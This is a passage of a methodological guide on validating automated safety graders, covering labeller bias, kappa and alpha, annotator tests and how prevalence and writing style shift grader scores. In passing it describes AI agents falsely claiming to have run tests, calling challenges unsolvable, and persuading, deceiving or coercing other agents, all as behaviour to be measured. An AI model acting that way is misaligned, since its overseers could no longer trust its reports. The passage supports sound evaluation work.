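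Some of these increases may reflect better labels, since a suggestion can remind someone of a theme they missed. Both tasks also allowed several defensible answers, so the effect may be smaller for something as recognisable as a refusal. But a team can't tell from the final labels whether the labeller noticed their own mistake or deferred to the model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three authors label 299 responses as sycophantic or not, with the grader's verdicts hidden. The three labelled independently, then discussed their differences, and each kept their own label if they still disagreed. The grader matched the majority label on 275 responses (92%). It caught all 131 that the majority called sycophantic and wrongly flagged 24 others. This perfect sensitivity is more informative than in *SchemeArena*, because the grader also correctly passed 144 responses.

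The grader and the authors disagreed in the same direction 24 times, which would be hard to explain if the authors had simply shared the grader's reading. The blinding seems to have left room for the labels to differ, but the labels can't show whether the grader is too strict or the authors are too lenient. The grader also did worse where the authors remained divided, matching the majority on 22 of 28 split cases compared with 251 of 269 unanimous ones.

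The discussion also made the labellers' judgments depend on one another. Their final labels agreed in 94% of pairwise comparisons, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that this does not measure independent agreement. A persuasive labeller can correct a mistake or spread one to the other two, and the final labels look the same either way.

In a second check, the grader matched 92 of 99 labels that five experts had settled together. The 99 examples came from the same hand-picked collection as the 27 examples in the grader's prompt. The 99 were properly held out, but they probably follow many of the same conventions as the prompt examples.

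### Criteria drift

Even someone who labels alone and never sees the grader's verdicts may not apply the same standard throughout. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) called this criteria drift. The study observed nine practitioners using a tool that turns a person's grades into automated checks. In most sessions, they graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities in tweets.

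Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two started by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades. As one participant put it, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading.

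New criteria often improve a rubric. The refusal grader got better when researchers noticed agents giving up and calling a challenge unsolvable. Relaxing a criterion to suit the outputs is riskier in safety work. After reading dozens of mildly misleading reports, a labeller may start to count only blatant lies as unsafe, and so judge the model against its own usual behaviour.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and lay users also refined their criteria after seeing outputs. The paper raises the question of whether they were discovering what they cared about or just reacting to the examples in front of them. It describes the change as more worrying in experts, whose criteria are supposed to come from their knowledge of the field. Having people grade a second, different sample would help separate the two explanations.

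Models can also shift a rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* warns that when a model revises a rubric for grading its own model family, the rubric can come to reflect that family's standard. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without using human labels made a panel of graders agree more with each other but not with people. But Nakamura and colleagues clarified vague instructions that people and models both followed, and this raised agreement among the people and between the people and the models.

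If the labelling standard drifts partway through, the grader usually looks worse, because a fixed prompt can't match both the early standard and the later one. Settling the definition on development examples and then labelling the test set from the beginning fixes this.

### Changing labels after a disagreement

During development, a disagreement between the grader and a label is a good reason to re-read the transcript. The label may be wrong, or the definition may need work, and the team is still deciding what it wants to measure. The labels in a test set, however, are used to estimate how often the grader is wrong. Revising them only where the grader disagrees biases that estimate, even if every revision is correct.

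The table shows this for 100 transcripts on which the grader and the original labels are each right 90 times. In the last column, a perfect reviewer has re-read every transcript where the two disagree and corrected the label if it was wrong.

| Transcripts that both got wrong | Agreement with the original labels | Agreement after the review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% |
| 1 (independent errors) | 82% | 91% |
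| 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 (identical errors) | 100% | 100% |

The grader's true accuracy is 90% in every row. The review works well when the grader's errors are independent of errors in the labels. Otherwise, it overstates accuracy by the share of transcripts that both got wrong, because nobody re-reads transcripts on which the grader and the labels agreed. Labels written by the people who built the grader are more likely to belong in the lower rows.

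Real reviewers also make mistakes, and the experiments on suggestions imply that they tend to accept a verdict they can see. In the running example, accepting the grader's verdict on one missed case and one false flag would raise F1 from 0.90 to 0.95.

A team that doubts its test labels can have someone relabel the whole set without seeing the grader's verdicts. If that is too much work, the reviewer should re-read the cases where the grader and the labels disagree, mixed with a random sample of those where they agree. If the review changes the definition of unsafe behaviour, the test set has become development data.

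### Keeping the authors' knowledge

Authors can have good reasons to label responses themselves, such as when the material is hazardous or distressing. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three authors checked a safety grader on 152 responses so that no outside workers would have to read them. They disagreed with the grader on about 11% of the responses it had flagged, judging them safe, so authors don't always endorse their own grader.

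Authors also understand the behaviour being graded, and cheap outside labels can be very noisy. Even on clear texts, crowd workers agreed with Nakamura and colleagues only 66% of the time. If errors were independent, a 90% accurate grader would appear 66% accurate when scored against labels that are 70% accurate.

Training labellers can pass on some of the authors' knowledge. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) asked people to label threats in driving scenes. Two of the researchers who labelled were at first about as inconsistent as the non-researchers, and the paper concludes that labellers need calibrated examples, not knowledge of how the test works. But examples also pass on the authors' blind spots. If implied claims are labelled safe in the training examples, a well-trained outsider will label them safe too.

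Untrained outsiders are more useful earlier, while the team is still writing the rubric. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people from varied backgrounds judged the safety of AI-generated images and often raised considerations that the standard safety categories left out, such as the link between an image's quality and how safe it seemed.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that keeps expert knowledge but removes much of the labels' dependence on the grader. For each harmful request, a language model writes a separate rubric from a general definition of the harm, and the grader uses that rubric. Three trained experts labelled 236 responses using only the general definition. They recorded their labels without seeing the rubrics, the grader's verdicts or each other's labels, and only then reviewed disagreements. All three agreed on 97.9% of the responses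 before any discussion.

The grader matched the majority label on 95.3% of responses with the rubrics and 86.9% with only the general definition. The experts never saw the rubrics, so the improvement can't have come from experts copying them. But the experts and the grader still share the general definition, so both could miss a harm it leaves out.

A small team can do something similar by asking a colleague on another safety project, who is already used to such material, to label the test set from the definition alone. If the colleague has time for only part of it, the authors can label the same transcripts and look at where the two sets of labels differ. With two possible labels, the grader's label must match one or the other on each of those transcripts. If there are ten and the grader matches the authors on nine, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen by chance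 only about 2% of the time. The authors may simply be right more often, so someone should read those ten transcripts before concluding that the grader shares the authors' errors.

The team should also report who labelled the examples, what they had seen and how often they agreed before any discussion. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for graders, adds questions about whether the criteria changed after tuning and why the team stopped development.

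## What inter-rater agreement shows and what it hides

High agreement between people who label separately shows that they apply a definition consistently, though they may all make the same mistakes. The agreement score is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because it depends heavily on how rare the unsafe behaviour is and on which labels go into the average.

### Kappa and alpha

Two people who labelled transcripts without reading them would still agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

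κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. In the running example, the grader and the team each labeled 20 of the 50 transcripts unsafe, or 40%. By chance, both would label 16% of transcripts unsafe (0.4 × 0.4) and 36% safe (0.6 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 52%. They agreed on 92%, which gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.83.

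Kappa treats both raters alike, so it barely distinguishes missed cases from false flags. A grader that missed four of the 20 unsafe transcripts and made no other mistakes would have a kappa of 0.83. One that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged four safe transcripts would have a kappa of 0.84. A safety team would usually much prefer the second grader.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

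α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *AltRA-Test* that alpha also works with more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales. On a 1-to-10 scale like Bloom's, for example, alpha can treat 6 versus 7 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 10. When two raters give yes-or-no labels and none are missing, alpha and kappa are nearly identical, and rare behaviour affects both in the same way.

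### Rare behaviour and low kappa

Suppose two people label 100 transcripts and agree on 94. Their kappa depends on how many transcripts they flag:

| | Each flags 50 | Each flags 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 47 | 1 |
| Both say safe | 47 | 93 |
| Only one says unsafe | 6 | 6 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 92.3% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.22 |

When each rater flags only four transcripts, kappa shows a problem that the 94% agreement rate hides. Together, the two raters flagged seven transcripts, but they agreed on only one of those. Nearly all their agreement came from transcripts that neither found suspicious.

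Careful raters can still have a low kappa if unsafe transcripts are rare. Two raters who each label 95% of unsafe transcripts and 95% of safe ones correctly, with independent errors, would have a kappa of 0.81 if half the transcripts were unsafe and 0.40 if 4% were. A team can therefore raise its kappa by adding unsafe examples to the gold set, even if nobody labels more accurately. Kappas from gold sets with different shares of unsafe transcripts are not comparable, and a paper that reports kappa should also print the four counts used to calculate it.

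### What counts as a good kappa

Papers often describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial" and a higher one as "almost perfect". These names come from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary. The bands don't account for prevalence or for how the team will use the labels. Agreement between the two careful raters above would drop from "almost perfect" to "fair" just because the behaviour became rarer.

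With 50 transcripts, the bands are also too narrow for the data. A standard approximation to kappa's standard error is

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, the standard error of kappa is 0.038/0.48 = 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.99. If we instead convert the Wilson interval for 46 agreements out of 50, holding chance agreement at 52%, we get 0.61 to 0.93. Under either interval, agreement could be "substantial" or "almost perfect". For the pair who each flagged four transcripts out of 100, a fuller version of the standard error formula gives a range of about −0.2 to 0.6.

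Fang and colleagues advise choosing a target level of agreement before labelling starts and basing it on how the labels will be used, such as to compare groups reliably. A team comparing two models' rates of false claims could work out how much disagreement would obscure a difference of the size it expects, and the name of an agreement band, such as "substantial", does not help with that calculation.

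### Matching the agreement between people

Agreement among human annotators indicates how much agreement a grader can achieve, which may be less than the team needs. Papers often argue that a grader is good enough because it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. This argument has some merit because, as Fang and colleagues point out, nobody should expect a model to match human annotators almost perfectly when the annotators reach only moderate agreement themselves.

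The argument from inter-rater agreement works best when the grader would replace one of several competent labellers. The grader is probably about as accurate as one of them if the labellers agree closely, their errors are mostly independent, and the grader matches each of them as well as they match each other.

If a grader only has to agree with people as often as they agree with each other, low human agreement makes that standard easy to meet. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of yes-or-no labels. A grader that agrees with them equally often can be wrong on one transcript in five. It would then be as accurate as either person, but that accuracy may be too low to measure a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts.

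Majority labels can also make the comparison unfair. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 82% of transcripts. The majority label of three such people is right 97% of the time, so a grader that is right only 84% of the time also agrees with that label on 82% of transcripts. Comparing the two figures would make the grader look as good as a person, although it makes 60% more mistakes. A fair comparison uses one person's labels as the reference for both figures, or compares the grader and one person with the same majority label from other people.

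*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake but averages over very different judgements. It studies whether reasoning models write harmful content in their reasoning even when the final answer looks safe. Two graders, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3, score each text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, including physical harm, election interference and intellectual property. A score of 4 or more counts as unsafe. To validate the graders, three people scored 80 texts on all twenty principles. The paper pools the resulting 1,600 items, one for each text and principle, and compares raters in pairs.

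| Average agreement | Between people | Between graders and people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, kappa for "unsafe" | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Reasoning, same score from 1 to 5 | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Final answer, kappa for "unsafe" | 0.683 | 0.741 |
| Final answer, same score from 1 to 5 | 84.3% | 86.7% |

The graders matched people better than people matched each other on every measure. This comparison is between individual raters, so it is reasonable evidence that either grader could replace one of these three people in this exercise. The paper describes the kappas of 0.708 and 0.741 as "substantial agreement".

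But the 1,600 items come from only 80 texts, so they are not independent. The paper also gives no confidence interval for the graders' lead over the people.

Pooling also mixes hard judgements with easy ones, such as whether advice on poisoning someone violates copyright. Kappa corrects for how often raters say "unsafe" overall, but not for some principles being plainly irrelevant to a text. In an extreme case, two raters might correctly call every text safe on 19 principles and label the twentieth by tossing separate coins. They would agree on 97.5% of the pooled labels and have a kappa of 0.49, despite having no agreement beyond chance on the only principle in doubt. The real raters surely did better, but only separate results for each principle would show by how much.

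The pooled agreement also does not test the verdict that the paper's main results rely on. Li and colleagues call a text unsafe if its highest score on any principle, averaged over the two graders, is at least 4. With twenty principles, each text has twenty chances of a false alarm. If the averaged score wrongly reached 4 on 1% of safe judgements, independently for each principle, 18% of entirely safe texts would count as unsafe. The false alarms probably cluster in fewer texts than that, but the possibility matters because Li and colleagues found that serious failures were sparse among the 41,000 prompts they gave each model. They chose the 80 validation texts to be balanced across types of failure, so agreement on that sample is weak evidence about false alarms in the full set.

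### A validation with 247 outside annotators

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *Inter-Agent Influence* and read many of the disagreements. They tested whether AI agents could sway other agents through persuasion, deception or coercion. In one scenario, an agent tries to get a reviewer to approve code with a security flaw. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, answered up to four yes-or-no questions about each transcript: whether the agent attempted persuasion, expressed a threat, refused its instructions or changed its proposal.

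The team recruited 247 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to check 300 transcripts. Two people checked each of 53 transcripts, and one person checked each of the rest. Annotators first answered the same questions as the grader without seeing its answers. They then saw the passages it had flagged as persuasion techniques, threats or false claims, and judged whether each label was correct.

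On the yes-or-no questions, the grader agreed with annotators 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45 and a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.49. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. The results varied by question:

| Question | Grader and annotator | Kappa | Two annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted persuasion | 75% | 0.47 | 58% | 0.17 |
| Expressed a threat | 82% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.39 |
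| Refused instructions | 70% | 0.24 | 66% | 0.08 |
| Changed the proposal | 73% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.09 |
| All four | 75% | 0.45 | 68% | 0.27 |

The grader did better than the human comparison on every question. For refusals, that standard was very low because two annotators hardly agreed beyond chance, so exceeding it does not validate the grader's answers. Annotators confirmed only 43% of the grader's labels that an agent had refused and 38% of its labels that an agent had changed the proposal, compared with 77% for attempted persuasion.

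The second part of the check shows the effect of lopsided labels. Annotators marked 85% of the grader's false-claim flags as correct, and pairs of annotators gave the same answer 77% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.01. With so many flags marked correct, two people would agree about that often by chance, so the 77% is not evidence that they could tell good flags from bad ones.

Some of the grader's apparent errors must be annotators' mistakes. On the yes-or-no questions where two annotators agreed, their answer matched the grader's 84% of the time. Under a simple model in which each annotator is right 80% of the time and all errors are independent, pairs would agree 68% of the time, which matches the observed rate. A grader that matched single annotators 75% of the time would then be right on about 92% of questions.

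That estimate is probably too generous, because the errors were not independent. Smith and colleagues read 48 disagreements, giving priority to cases where both annotators had rejected the grader's verdict. In 12 of them, the grader's verdict violated its rubric. Six of these were false refusals, in which the grader counted an agent as refusing its instructions when the agent had only declined the reviewer's request for changes or explained that it had no authority to make them, so the team concluded that its published refusal rates are upper bounds. In the other six, the grader labelled threats or punitive actions as persuasion techniques.

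Almost all of the remaining 36 disagreements came from ambiguity in the rubric. The grader counted any offer by the agent to change the proposal, but annotators consistently excluded offers made after the reviewer had rejected the proposal. For three persuasion techniques, the examples in the rubric were broader than the definitions. The grader tended to follow the examples, while annotators, who had seen both, tended to follow the definitions.

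No agreement score could have shown whether the grader broke its rubric or the rubric was ambiguous. The first problem needs a better prompt, while the second needs a decision about what to measure. The grader and the annotators disagreed on a quarter of the answers, but annotators disagreed with each other even more often. The team could measure disagreement between annotators only because 53 transcripts had two annotators.

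### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a statistical test. It measures whether a model represents a group of labellers about as well as one of its own members does. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same randomly chosen items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items.
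2. The team sets one person's labels aside. For each item, it calculates what share of the remaining people agree with the grader, and what share agree with the excluded person.
3. The team counts the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the excluded person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. A significance test checks whether the grader's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
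5. The team repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half the people.

Suppose three people label the running example's 50 transcripts, and we compare the grader with one of them by how well each matches the other two. They tie on 40 transcripts, the person does better on six, and the grader does better on four. Ties count for both, so the grader does at least as well as the person on 44 of 50 transcripts (0.88), and the person does at least as well as the grader on 46 (0.92). If comparing the grader with each of the other two people gives the same results, the grader passes with the allowance for experts but fails with the allowance for crowd workers.

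The allowance therefore needs as much justification as the result. Expert labels are expensive, but people often pay for them because mistakes have serious consequences, which is a reason to make the allowance smaller. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of annotation mistakes among the factors to consider.

The basic test is also unreliable for rare behaviour. If five of 100 transcripts are unsafe and three people label all 100 correctly, a grader that never flags anything does as well as the excluded person on 95% of transcripts, while the person does at least as well as the grader on all of them. The gap of 0.05 is small enough for the grader to pass with either allowance. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test for imbalanced labels, and a team looking for rare behaviour should use it or at least examine the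 unsafe transcripts separately.

A rubric with several labels needs several tests. Researchers judged models on ten aspects of emotional support, using a dataset of advice to queer teenagers. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects.

The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but AltRA-Test, its successor by Omar and colleagues, does not. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and compares the alphas before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. The grader that never flags anything would fail this test, because when people agree perfectly, the 10% allowance is zero.

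In simulations with known answers and 100 items, AltRA-Test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. It needs more items when there are only two possible labels, as is common in safety work. Low human agreement undermines this test too. A model that answered at random never passed when human agreement, measured by alpha, was above 0.1, but it sometimes passed below that, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

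One of their 20 real datasets, DICES-350, contains chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. The human labels only just reached that minimum, with an alpha of 0.20. Alpha fell for ten of the 11 models when the model's label replaced a human one. Across all the datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when the researchers used each model's best prompting method. The second figure is probably somewhat too favourable because the researchers selected among prompts.

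A gold set with one label per transcript cannot support either test, because it doesn't show how much people differ. Collecting three labels for each of the running example's 50 transcripts would mean 150 labels. A team with only one expert can use another version of Calderon and colleagues' test, which assumes the expert is right and compares how well the grader and less expert people match the expert's labels.

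### When more than one label is defensible

Adding labellers helps if each transcript has one correct label that people sometimes miss, but it doesn't settle how to label a transcript that reasonably supports two. If an agent says "everything should be passing now" without having run the tests, a careful reader might call the statement either a false claim or just a prediction. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem, which they later called rating indeterminacy.

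Guerdan and colleagues distinguish forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from response sets, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable. A rater who picks "safe" under forced choice may think the item is clearly safe, or may think either label is reasonable. They prove that it is impossible to tell from forced choices alone how many raters held each view, even if no rater makes a mistake.

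When labellers agree on transcripts that could reasonably have either label, their agreement can lead a team to choose the wrong grader. Suppose that 30 of 100 transcripts are clearly unsafe, 50 are clearly safe and 20 are doubtful, and the labellers choose "safe" for all 20 doubtful ones. Grader A gets every clear case right but labels the doubtful ones "unsafe", so it agrees with the labellers 80% of the time. Grader B gets ten clear cases wrong but labels the doubtful ones "safe", so it agrees 90% of the time and the team would choose it. If the labellers had marked both labels as acceptable for the doubtful transcripts, A would have scored 100% and B 90%.

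Guerdan and colleagues also found, in simulations, that agreement with a single forced label was an unreliable way to pick a grader when people and models resolved doubt in opposite directions. Collecting three labels per item instead of one helped more than any other change they tested. Adding a "maybe" option helped nearly as much, since one label per item then worked as well as three forced choices.

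They also compared five models as graders of toxic comments. Raters had to pick a single label for each comment, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the majority labels. If the assumed share was 20% or less, it was also the best model for deciding which comments to block. At 40%, its decisions matched the human standard on 42% of comments, while Mistral Small's matched on all of them. The choice of grader can therefore depend heavily on information missing from the labels, and this case study can't establish which model was better.

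The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Forced-choice validation sometimes selected a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

A small team can collect the missing information by adding "both labels are defensible" to its labelling form and giving the grader the same option. It should keep those transcripts in the gold set and report them separately, since dropping them would remove the cases where the definition matters most. It also has to decide whether to count a transcript as unsafe when calling it deceptive is merely defensible, a choice that forced labels would hide in a single figure. In the example with 20 doubtful transcripts, the rate of unsafe behaviour is 30% if only clear cases count and 50% if doubtful ones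 count too.

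## When the gold set does not resemble the transcripts being graded

Even if every label in the team's gold set is correct, the F1 of 0.90 describes only the 50 transcripts the team picked, and the grader will run on 10,000 others. Those transcripts may have a smaller share of unsafe cases, a different mix of obvious and subtle ones, or a different source model, scenario, writing style or language. A smaller share of unsafe cases lowers F1 even if the grader's error rates stay the same. Subtler cases and unfamiliar kinds of text can raise the error rates.

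### The same grader at 40% and at 1% unsafe

Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. If 400 of 1,000 transcripts are unsafe, it catches 360, misses 40 and wrongly flags 60 of the 600 safe ones, so its F1 is 720/(720 + 60 + 40), or 0.88. If only 10 of 1,000 are unsafe, it catches 9, misses 1 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 safe ones, so its F1 falls to 18/(18 + 99 + 1), or 0.15. Most of its flags are now false because nearly all the transcripts are safe.

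For a prevalence of π, the general formula is

F1 = 2π × sensitivity / (π × (1 + sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 86% | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.002 |

A grader with an F1 of 0.15 can still be useful, because someone who read only the 108 flagged transcripts would find nine of the ten unsafe ones. But a reader who saw "F1 = 0.88" and assumed that most flags were correct would be wrong, since only nine of the 108 were.

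The running example's grader has a specificity of 28/30, so its F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.21 if 1% of the new transcripts were unsafe. This forecast is rough because it depends heavily on a specificity estimated from 30 transcripts. The interval for specificity, 0.79 to 0.98, corresponds to an F1 between 0.08 and nearly 0.5. To keep an F1 of 0.88 at 1% prevalence with the same sensitivity, a grader would need a specificity of about 99.85%. Showing a specificity that high with 95% confidence would take about 2,000 safe transcripts with no false flags.

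F1 can also fall when a grader's accuracy rises. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. The first set had 400 responses, including refusals. The second had 330 responses and no refusals, and only 73 (22%) were successful jailbreaks. The best grader, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. Its F1 fell from 0.925 on the first set to 0.893 on the second, although its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 95.2%.

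The published scores imply that about 53% of the first set was unsafe, and that JADES's sensitivity rose from 91% on that set to 92% on the second, and its specificity from 94% to 96%. The runner-up, StrongREJECT, also improved on both measures, yet both graders' F1 scores fell. Mu takes the lower F1 scores as a sign that responses other than refusals are harder to classify, but for these two graders they reflect only the smaller share of unsafe responses in the second set.

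In other cases, prevalence explains only part of the fall. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) used GPT-5 to grade 1,250 prompts and their responses for four kinds of harm, which gave 5,000 judgements of prompts and 5,000 of responses. Human labels were "unsafe" for 854 of the prompt judgements but only 146 of the response judgements. The grader's F1 was 0.866 on prompts and 0.312 on responses, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.8% to 93.4%.

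Harmful cases were less common among the responses than among the prompts, which would have lowered the grader's F1 to about 0.56 even if its error rates had stayed the same. The rest of the fall came mainly from missed cases, as sensitivity dropped from 0.92 to 0.48. The responses were a different kind of text from the prompts, which annotators had written to fit definitions of each harm, and were typically about ten times as long. Many errors involved educational explanations of harmful subjects. Adding labelled examples from the same data to the grader's prompt hardly helped.

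### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Like those two measures, it doesn't change when a team adds more safe transcripts of the same kind. For GPT-5 in the last example, J falls from about 0.88 on prompts to 0.43 on responses. Unlike the drop in F1, this drop reflects only the change in error rates.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should use J to choose graders for comparing models. If a model's true rate of unsafe behaviour is x, the share of outputs that the grader flags is

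Flagged share = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Subtracting this expression for one model from the same expression for another gives

Difference in flagged share = J × true difference

A grader with a J of 0.80 therefore shrinks a true gap of 10 percentage points to 8, on average. At a J of zero, the gap disappears. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it ranks graders exactly as J does and uses a more familiar scale. Random guessing scores 0.5 on that scale.

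One of their examples compares two graders on 1,000 labelled outputs, of which 83 are violations:

| | Violations caught | False flags | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 63 | 133 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Grader B | 47 | 69 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

B scores slightly higher than A on F1, but A scores clearly higher on J. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders, each used to rank five models by their rate of violations. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the grader with the best model ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

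This is a good case for J over F1 when unsafe behaviour is fairly common. For rare behaviour, J has a weakness that the simulation mostly missed. It measures how much of the true gap between models survives grading, but not how much noise false flags add. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe. One grader has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 (J = 0.80), and another has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.999 (J of about 0.60). The first flags 10.8% of outputs, nearly all of them wrongly, and would need almost eight times as many outputs as the second to detect the same small difference between models. The simulation used models with true rates from 1% to 50% and drew graders' sensitivities and false-positive rates evenly from 0 to 1, so very few graders had a specificity near 0.999.

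F1 computed on the team's gold set would be misleading in the same way. At 40% prevalence, the first grader has an F1 of 0.88 and the second 0.75, but at 1% their scores are 0.15 and 0.71. A team should therefore publish sensitivity and specificity separately, so that readers can work out how a grader would perform at the prevalence they expect.

J also does not correct for small samples. In the running example it is 0.83, plus or minus about 0.16. Collot and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument assumes a grader has the same error rates on every model it compares.

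### Easy examples make graders look good

A medical test's error rates depend on who is tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rarer. One reason is that patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. A grader's sensitivity and specificity can likewise change when a team moves from a gold set full of unsafe cases to ordinary transcripts, even though neither formula includes prevalence.

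Suppose the team's grader catches 98% of explicit false claims, such as "I ran the tests", but only 40% of implied ones. If 18 of the 20 unsafe transcripts in the gold set contain explicit claims, the grader should catch about 18 of the 20, which is what the team saw. If half the false claims in the new transcripts are implied, the grader's sensitivity will fall to 0.69. The team couldn't have predicted this from the confusion matrix, because only two of the unsafe transcripts in the gold set contain implied claims.

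Easy cases get into gold sets because authors can label them confidently, labellers agree on them, and anyone who writes a synthetic example of deception will usually make the deception plain. Dropping unclear cases also makes a gold set easier. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* illustrates this bias by deliberately excluding the 241 blood samples with intermediate results on the reference test, more than a quarter of the total, and keeping the 615 clear-cut ones.

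The choice of safe examples matters just as much. Chao and colleagues included 100 harmless examples whose requests can look dangerous. One of their candidate graders, a classifier released with the HarmBench benchmark, wrongly flagged many of these. Its false-positive rate was 26.8% on the full set, compared with about 16% on HarmBench's own validation set. The rate would probably have been even lower on a gold set whose safe examples were all plain refusals.

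Plain refusals cause another problem because they share a style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that if 80% of the safe answers in a gold set contain an apology, high agreement can't show whether the grader recognises safety or just apologies. They asked 11 models which of two responses was safer when the two differed only by an added apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. The effect was much smaller when the responses came from different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers then changed its win rate by at most 15 points. The graders date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But models that agreed more with people were not necessarily less sensitive to such features, so a good agreement score would not have shown which grader was safer to use.

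### One grader on several gold sets

Several research groups have tested the HarmBench classifier, so its results show how much a score can depend on the examples:

| Examples | Number | Share unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's validation set, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* | 596 | About 45% | 90% |
| Mu's set with refusals | 400 | About 53% | 88% |
| Chao and colleagues' full set | 300 | 37% | 78% |
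| A balanced sample of Chao and colleagues' set | 100 | 50% | 83% |
| The same 100, rewritten as stories | 100 | 50% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests, in *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Part of a set of 2,746 | 50% | 45% |

The share of unsafe examples varies too little to explain the fall from 90% to 45%. The classifier was most accurate on the dataset that HarmBench's developers built to validate it, with a sensitivity of 0.974, a precision of 0.835 and an F1 of 0.90.

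*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* used the same 596 responses to test three small general-purpose models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their precision ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, but their F1 scores were only 0.11 to 0.72 because they missed many jailbreaks. The weakest flagged just 18 responses and was right about 16, which gave it a precision of 0.89 and a J of 0.05. These results are weak evidence of how a strong model with a careful prompt would perform, since the paper used one short, untuned rubric. They do show that the F1 of 0.90 doesn't carry over to another grader on the same data, or to the same grader on other data.

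#### Changing only the style

The two rows with 100 examples come from *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), which isolated the effect of writing style. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses as a bulleted list, as formal news and as a story, without changing its meaning. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for every list and story, and for 99% of the news versions.

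The storytelling style caused the most trouble:

| Grader | Unsafe responses missed, original | Unsafe responses missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
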